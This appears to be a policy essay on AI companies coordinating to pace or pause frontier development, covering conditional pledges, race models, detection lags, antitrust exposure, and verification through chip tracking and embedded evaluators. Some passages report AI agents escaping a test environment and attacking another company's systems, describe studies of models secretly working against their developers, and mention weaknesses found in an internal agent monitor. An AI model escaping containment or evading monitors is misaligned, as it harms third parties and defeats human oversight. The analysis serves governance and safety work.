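| Pledge with a threshold | Enough builders have signed | Whoever keeps the list | One refusal blocks it, or some builders stay free |
| Stopping in turn | The previous builder has stopped | Each builder, from what it can see | The first to stop depends on more followers |
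| Pause after a failed test | A model shows a dangerous ability | The developer, an auditor or a regulator | False alarms become more frequent |
| Helping a rival | A careful rival is close to success | The builder that made the promise | Several rivals may qualify, and the rest keep racing |

A pledge to hold back can be set to take effect only if enough builders sign, just as crowdfunding sites charge backers only if a project reaches its target. The hard part is deciding how many signatures to require. Suppose each builder is 95% likely to sign, independently of the others. A pledge that requires every builder to sign takes effect 77% of the time with five builders, 36% with twenty and less than 1% with a hundred. If it requires only 16 of the twenty, it takes effect more than 99% of the time, but up to four builders may keep building.

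Builders that share one risk need everyone to sign the agreement to hold back, while builders with separate risks can accept an agreement that takes effect with fewer signatures. A builder whose signature is essential can demand payment for it, even if it would be glad to stop.

In an assurance game, two builders can stop one after the other without a signed agreement. If one visibly stops, the other gets a payoff of 4 for stopping and 3 for going ahead, so it stops too. The first can foresee this, so it is willing to stop first. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such tests. They had already agreed to hold talks before the announcement, so it was at most part of the cause.

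With twenty builders, the first to stop needs nineteen others to follow. If each is 95% likely to follow, all of them do so only 38% of the time. If they decide one after another and take a month each, the first builder waits 19 months to find out. It can limit its loss by offering a year's pause one month at a time and renewing it only if the others match it, which risks a month of its lead instead of a year. But builders may copy a breach as readily as they copy restraint, as people did when they took turns in the donation experiment.

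*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the related work, and the other developers stop too once they are notified. They resume when they have adequate safeguards. In the first of four versions, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

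Because one failed test stops everybody, false alarms halt the industry more often when there are more developers. If each developer has a 3% chance in any quarter of wrongly finding a danger, the industry stops needlessly in 14% of quarters with five developers and 46% with twenty. Developers that test their own models also have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangers. One that has fallen behind, however, might welcome a failed test that stops the leader, and a shared auditor reduces both temptations.

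OpenAI made the most unusual of these promises in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

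Keeping this promise would end a race between two builders, but in a race among five it would combine two of them and might make the other three hurry. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success, and a company that considers itself the most careful will rarely conclude that a rival qualifies. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google in late 2026.

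### What AI companies have promised

A company can say it would like everyone to slow down, promise to slow down if others do, or slow down by itself. Until the summer of 2026, the leaders of AI companies mostly did the first.

Anthropic had promised more in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to pausing training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did, except in an extreme emergency. A 2024 revision contained a broader exception. Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without comparable ones, because it would then be adding little to the risk. This is the argument from replacement. But Anthropic also promised that in such a case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

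In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop alone. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The more rivals there are at the front, the less likely any one company is to judge that it is leading.

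At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on a panel with Hassabis, said that he would also like more time, but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could settle it. Both men stated preferences, but neither proposed an agreement to sign or a way to tell whether his condition had been met.

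In July an accident led OpenAI to halt some of its work without waiting for other companies to do the same. About 1,200 AI agents that it was testing escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of the model host Hugging Face. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused one kind of training and stopped work on its next model, Astra. By early November it had released Astra. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying after the incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

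Later in July, employees of the leading companies signed a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing development so that safety work can keep up. CNA lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, interpret the statement as a request for the option to slow down, and recommend preparing that option now with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves. OpenAI endorsed the statement, but said only that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future".

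Amodei made a more definite proposal on 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down now because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

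His plan had three steps. The first was the access for outside evaluators that Anthropic promised unconditionally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The Los Angeles Times describes possible agreements ranging from a ban on a few dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, through joint testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to a full pause, which would be the hardest to achieve.

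In the replies Berkowitz reports from the other leading companies, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right". Neither Hassabis nor Musk promised anything specific in his reply. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. A pledge that needed every leading American developer to join would therefore have failed at the outset.

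In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of this rule as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

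The table separates what companies have undertaken to do alone from what depends on others.

| Step | Who supports it | Does it depend on others? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop competing and help a careful rival | OpenAI, in its charter | Yes | Not used |
| Admit outside evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | Under way at Anthropic |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next | Anthropic | No | Adopted as an experiment |
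| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | No | Due to last until January |
| Limit the rate of progress | Amodei and Altman; Hassabis and Musk in general terms | Yes | No agreed limit |
| Pause everywhere | Hassabis, if everyone joins | Yes | A preference only |

No rival could enforce any of these promises in court, and a company could withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew its earlier one. The unconditional steps are also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the 14-day wait stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would delay it by about two months. In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay postpones full automation by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the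 meantime, though he thinks this figure is a slight underestimate.

These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty, but a simple calculation also gives a modest delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic's models would take six more generations to get from the start of self-improvement to a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add at most 12 weeks.

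The evaluators could matter more, because companies can agree on a speed limit more easily if someone inside each company can check that it is being followed. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are giving evaluators less access than promised, because the laboratories also have intellectual property to protect.

### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

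The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that audits and safety rules would burden new companies far more than rich, established ones. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be, because Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

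The objection that such rules protect the leading companies is stronger against some rules than others. An audit with a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier has the opposite effect, because it delays only companies that have such a model and lets followers catch up. A cap that froze every company at its current level would protect the leaders most. Amodei responds to the charge of a private deal by saying he would prefer regulation of all the leading American companies, including those unwilling to cooperate.

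Commercial motives make the promises weaker evidence of sincerity. An analyst told TheWrap in September that investors would pay for Anthropic's reputation for safety when it went public. According to Parekh, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not expect the 14-day wait to cost the company much.

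### Does it give China the lead?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that China will not join it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China". Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips to lengthen the American lead, because the size of that lead limits any slowdown. He also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

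Chip controls may gain time, but they make a conditional promise to China less attractive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which called the proposed agreement a club whose rules exist before its guest list. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being the only one, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. The last outcome ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. On that reasoning, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would do more for an agreement than restricting its chip supply. Amodei's September essay has much less about sharing evidence than about chips.

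Lifland proposes instead that the countries stop in turn, starting with the leader. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. A two-month pause would use up only part of the American lead, provided the government can restart the work quickly and the negotiators can tell when China has refused.

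### When the condition will never come true

A company that promises to stop once every other company and country stops may be committing to nothing. Suppose it values the goodwill from signing such a pledge at 0.5 and the loss from holding back at 10. It expects to gain by signing if it thinks the pledge has less than a 5% chance of taking effect, even if it would hate to stop. So signing a pledge with an impossible condition doesn't show whether a company wants to slow down.

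Defenders can reply that the condition is meant to make the promise easy to sign, so that a company can sign before it trusts its rivals. Once most have signed, the few that refuse have to explain themselves and may face pressure from employees and customers. Both points hold only if the condition can be met. A company that means its promise will therefore try to get the condition met, for example by naming the parties it needs, agreeing on a test and paying for inspection.

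On this measure the record is mixed. Amodei has proposed who should hold back, in what order, and how to check that they do, and his company has begun with the part it can do alone. But in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons. He feared that authoritarian states would build the technology first, he expected great benefits from AI, and he believed that companies could build it safely, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused. thezvi therefore asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties. Until he answers, his rivals cannot know whether any commitment from others would lead Anthropic to stop completely.

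### Why the promise may be illegal

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem, because antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some of these agreements, including price fixing and simple deals to limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. For others, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement among AI companies to slow down could count as a limit on output, in which case a good safety reason would probably not make it legal.

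In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind from a society of engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and justified the ban by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe construction. Holland & Knight think a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court from a promise to slow down collectively. An existing law on joint research gives companies only partial protection.

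Even an unaccepted offer can raise antitrust problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. On a call with investors, its chief executive had described how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, without alleging that the rival had accepted. A public promise to slow down if named competitors do the same has a similar form, although its purpose is safety rather than higher prices.

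On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the leaders' public agreement six days earlier was an illegal deal to slow development that would make subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement, whose signatories had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

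A builder in an assurance game would answer that no company can responsibly stop alone if stopping alone achieves nothing, but that answer may not help in court. The plaintiffs, however, have to show that one essay and several approving posts amounted to an agreement, and that it harmed customers. Both may be difficult to show, since the companies have announced no common limit on speed.

In his September essay, Amodei had already asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin safety work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Both positions can be right, because the legal risk depends on the subject. Companies can probably discuss how to test a model or stop an attack,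 but an agreement on how fast each may train its next model carries much more legal risk.

Regulators from both parties were unenthusiastic about a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that real collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, and alluded to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. But that policy does not settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop their systems or when they release them.

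The same gap appears in a bipartisan bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Just Security says it would protect companies that work together on security risks, such as attempts to copy a model by training on its answers. Companies could more safely warn each other of a danger, but the bill would not clearly protect an agreement to stop because of one.

In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether existing law is enough when competing companies agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, or whether those companies need special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Guidance would help because, as Lawfare points out, the possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating at all. Companies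 could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a draft pledge, though a favourable answer would not prevent customers from suing.

The law is thus most lenient towards steps a company takes alone and without conditions, such as the 14-day wait, and strictest towards a joint limit on speed, which could slow development far more. A limit set by legislation would avoid the conflict, since a company that obeys a law is not making a deal with its rivals. The plaintiffs in California accept that companies may ask for such a law.

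## How quickly a broken promise must be noticed

A builder that holds back only if others do needs to know when one of them breaks the promise. The detection lag is the time between a builder breaking the promise and the others learning of it. With a lag of a week, a builder that secretly resumes work gains a week's progress before anyone responds, but with a lag of two years it may already have won the prize. How short the lag must be depends on how much a builder can gain in that time, how dangerous the technology is and how far the builders trust each other.

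### Two firms that see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until each stops for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced firm's level determines the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk disappears once both have stopped. A firm gains by going a little further if this raises its profits at a faster rate than it risks losing them all.

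In one example, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate β = 0.3. The parameter γ = 1 sets how strongly a firm's share depends on being ahead. The danger starts at λ₀ = 0.2, which means roughly an 18% chance of disaster in one unit of time, and grows at a rate κ = 0.4, so at technology level t it is 0.2e^(0.4t).

When the firms are level, advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of β + γ/2 = 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the growing prize and 0.5 from taking some of the rival's share. The danger reaches 0.8 at t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.47. If firms can see each other's advances instantly, no firm goes beyond this upper limit.

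The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, and the leading firm always gets at least that far. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist, although it still gains a little market share by advancing. Its gain at level t is 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), which equals the danger when t is about 1.91.

The table also includes a lone builder that owns the whole prize. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would stop at the same point as the lone builder, because advancing together leaves their shares unchanged.

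| Situation | Rate of gain when it stops | Stops at | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone builder, or two firms bound to stop together | 0.30 | 1.01 | 22% |
| Firm whose rival never left the start (lower limit) | 0.43 | 1.91 | 44% |
| Two level firms (upper limit) | 0.80 | 3.47 | 78% |

The upper limit follows from reasoning backwards. Suppose both firms have reached 3.47 and one stops. The other sees this at once and stops too, because it would lose by going further while its rival stayed at 3.47. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping would end the race. If it carried on, it would earn at most what it could earn against a rival that stayed at 3.47, which is less than it gets by stopping.

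Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it and face the same choice with one fewer active rival, until the last firm also prefers to stop. Perfect observation therefore stops the race eventually, though not at the point the firms would have chosen together. The upper limit can also rise with the number of firms. If ten level firms compete for shares under the same formula, each has nine-tenths of the market left to take instead of half. The rate of gain rises to 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and the upper limit to 4.48, by which point the chance of disaster is 92%.

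### When the news is slow

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues.

In one example, the danger is constant and so high that a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Taking a firm's current profit per unit of time as 1, its expected profits are worth 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both race until disaster, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out. Stopping alone is better than racing as long as the rival takes less than 15 units of time, on average, to find out. With a 15-unit lag, the news has only about a 6% chance of reaching the rival before a disaster, but stopping together is worth so much more than racing that the firm accepts those odds.

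If news travels more slowly than this, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium alongside both firms stopping. If it travels faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each firm would still rather stop second, because it gains a small lead while the news travels. The firms may therefore continue past the upper limit, but when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

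The tolerable lag is shorter when the technology is less dangerous, because racing is less harmful. If the danger in the example is 0.6 instead of 1, the critical lag falls from 15 units to 7.

### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm knows the other will stop if it sees a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. A company convinced that the technology is safe might behave this way.

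Doubt creates three zones of trust. In the example with a danger of 1 and an average lag of 2 units, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is the kind that would stop:

- **Below about 9%**, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Between 9% and 17%**, two willing firms may stop together on an agreed date, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.
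- **Above 17%**, stopping first can pay, which limits how often two willing firms end up racing forever. If each thinks there is an even chance that its rival is willing, that happens at most about 4% of the time.

Somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. The table shows what a firm can expect when it thinks there is an 8% chance its rival is willing to stop.

| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Let the date pass and wait for proof | Stop first, with no agreed date | Race until disaster |
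|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 units | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 4 units, a firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to keep going until it has proof that its rival stopped. With a lag of 1 unit, proof comes sooner, so a firm loses less by waiting for it, and both firms prefer to wait. But the lag is still too long for either to gain by stopping first, so both race until disaster. With a lag of 0.25 units, stopping first is better than racing because a willing rival will soon follow.

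In this example, faster news does harm only when the average lag is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, and only among firms that put the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. This is a reason to have fast monitoring working before the agreed date and to penalise any builder that lets the date pass while it waits for proof, but the effect is too limited to justify secrecy in general.

Even instant detection cannot fully replace trust. In this example, a firm with instant detection stops first only if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will follow, or 13% if the danger is 0.6. These thresholds are low because a race is almost certain to end in disaster soon.

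### When rivals can hide their best models

Pacing requires checking more than whether builders have stopped, because they keep advancing and can speed up again at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to a maximum of 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and pausing there does not end the danger.

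A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. When firms decide on the basis of their current positions, Fudenberg and Koh find three regions of risk:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever the situation is not.

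With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that pace themselves would then give up little speed, so a smaller danger would make pacing worthwhile.

The firms in this model can see each other's capabilities, but AI companies often keep their best models private for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which an AI model becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races at full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. If g = 0.5, six months of secret racing produces a lead of three months of full-speed progress, which the firm keeps even if its rival then races too.

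The table applies their formula to a constant danger, with a discount rate of 3. The last column treats one unit of time as a year. Over that year, a racing firm's profits would grow about sevenfold if its rival made no progress.

| Danger when ahead of safety research | Longest lag that sustains pacing | If a unit is one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5 weeks |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10 weeks |
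| 0.8 | 0.35 | 18 weeks |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 32 weeks |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

These firms care little about the distant future. Halving their discount rate would raise the time limit for noticing a broken promise, at a danger of 0.7, from 10 weeks to about 24. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a promise that works with monthly disclosure could fail with yearly disclosure.

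In this version, hidden models neither earn money nor cause harm until their developer deploys them. Real internal models can do both. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July attacked another company's systems before any release, and a private model can also speed up its developer's research. Waiting for the public launch could therefore be more dangerous than it is in this version.

### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its conduct

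Older research suggests that information about rivals can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong's model to races in which luck matters as well as capability. In this version, two states choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster.

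Learning a rival's capability has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In the main example, knowing each other's capabilities becomes more dangerous than not knowing once the "decisiveness" of the race exceeds about 6. At that value, a state ahead by 0.1 on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44 wins 65% of the time, and a state ahead by 0.5 wins 95%.

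The missile race of the 1950s shows how bad information can also fuel competition. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately expected them to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to a belief that the United States was behind. But the build-up continued after the country learned it was far ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

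The two lines of research fit together because their builders observe different things. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how strong their rival is and then each make a single choice about safety. They have made no promise, and neither can respond to what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a builder learns whether its rival has stopped or kept to the agreed pace, and can respond. News about a rival's capability is therefore most useful when there is an agreed limit to compare it with. Without one, a builder may learn only that its rival is close behind.

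An inspector could reduce the danger by reporting whether a company is within the limit, without saying how close it is. This would also protect trade secrets. A limit on capability would still require someone to measure capability, but only the inspector would need to know the measurement.

### What someone would have to see

A serious agreement on AI would need to cover several kinds of activity, and each leaves different evidence.

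| Activity | Possible breach | Time to notice it | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | A hidden data centre | Before it can finish a prohibited training run | Chipmakers, satellites, intelligence agencies |
| Training large models | A run above the agreed limit on declared chips | Hours to months, depending on the limit | Inspectors and meters on site |
| Using internal models | Advancing faster than agreed, or using a new model too soon | Probably weeks | Evaluators and employees |
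| Research on new methods | Banned experiments on a few chips | Possibly never | Colleagues and whistleblowers |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide controlling chips into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones that their owners have hidden, and making sure monitored chips are not used for anything prohibited. They expect hidden chips to become the hardest problem as dangerous systems need less computing power. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Inspectors at a known site can measure its power and network use, rerun declared work or, as a last resort, turn off the electricity.

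Satellites can usually find a data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. A site of this size draws around 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks too large for its fairly small building. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if their owners try to hide them.

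Sales records and company documents help fill the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. But their detection limit rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

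How quickly inspectors must find a site depends on the agreed limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long a site would take to reach three of these limits if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's usual maximum.

| Chips at the site | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
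|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Under the strictest limit, a declared site with 10,000 chips could break the agreement in the week between inspections, so it would need continuous monitoring. Under the loosest limit, inspectors would have months to find even a very large hidden site. But a loose limit will not stay safe for long if better methods keep reducing the computation needed to build a dangerous model.

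Inspectors also need a way to check a site without learning its owner's secrets or trusting its owner's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recording would provide raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but inspectors would need other methods to establish whether that use was allowed.

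Research is harder to watch than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis that found developers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to create about half of the new methods behind two leading language models. No known technique could find every group of chips that small. Some ideas work only at large scale, though, and testing those takes enough computing power to attract attention.

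Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on research. Many rely on people instead of machines, and several are not ready to use. American regulators offer two models. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, but no member has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well they would work in a crisis.

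Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance leading AI systems, and inspectors could interview many of them. Interviews will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, since a builder can copy those systems and run them in secret.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access inside a company has to check whether it is using a new model to improve the next one, because satellites cannot show this. In 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, gained more of this access than any outside group was previously known to have had.

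For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment ended on 16 March and METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks later. In the example with a danger of 0.7, pacing would barely survive if it took that long to notice a broken promise.

In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can remove narrowly defined information, but METR can publicly dispute the removals. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.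 Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the researchers' access to that of the resident inspectors regulators place in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, who answer to a regulator that can punish the bank, METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic chose to let it in.

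OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will see selected models, training data and monitoring systems. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

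Evaluators have found problems that companies missed. In May METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In October an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An agreement that relied on such a system to report breaches would have the same weaknesses.

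They can also measure the pace of development, which a speed limit would require. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI research and development was speeding up at Anthropic in October 2026. But because Anthropic can require redactions, rivals may not see all the evidence behind such an assessment, and would then have to rely partly on METR's judgment.

Evaluators' independence matters for the same reason. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has called for barring embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.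 Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, but Tom's Guide describes the $1 billion linked to the deal as the amount each company expects to invest in AI safety over five years, not as a fee.

When rivals make a promise to each other, an immediate warning of a breach is more useful than a public report weeks later. An evaluator could notify the other companies on the day it found a breach and publish the details later. The terms reported so far deal mainly with publication. They also do little to reassure China, which has no reason to accept the word of an American nonprofit that an American company invited in. An agreement between the United States and China would need inspectors whom both accept, or evidence that each can check for itself.

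### More builders and more sites

If every party inspects every other, two parties need two inspection arrangements, five need 20, and twenty need 380. A shared inspectorate would need only one arrangement with each party, but every party would have to trust it.

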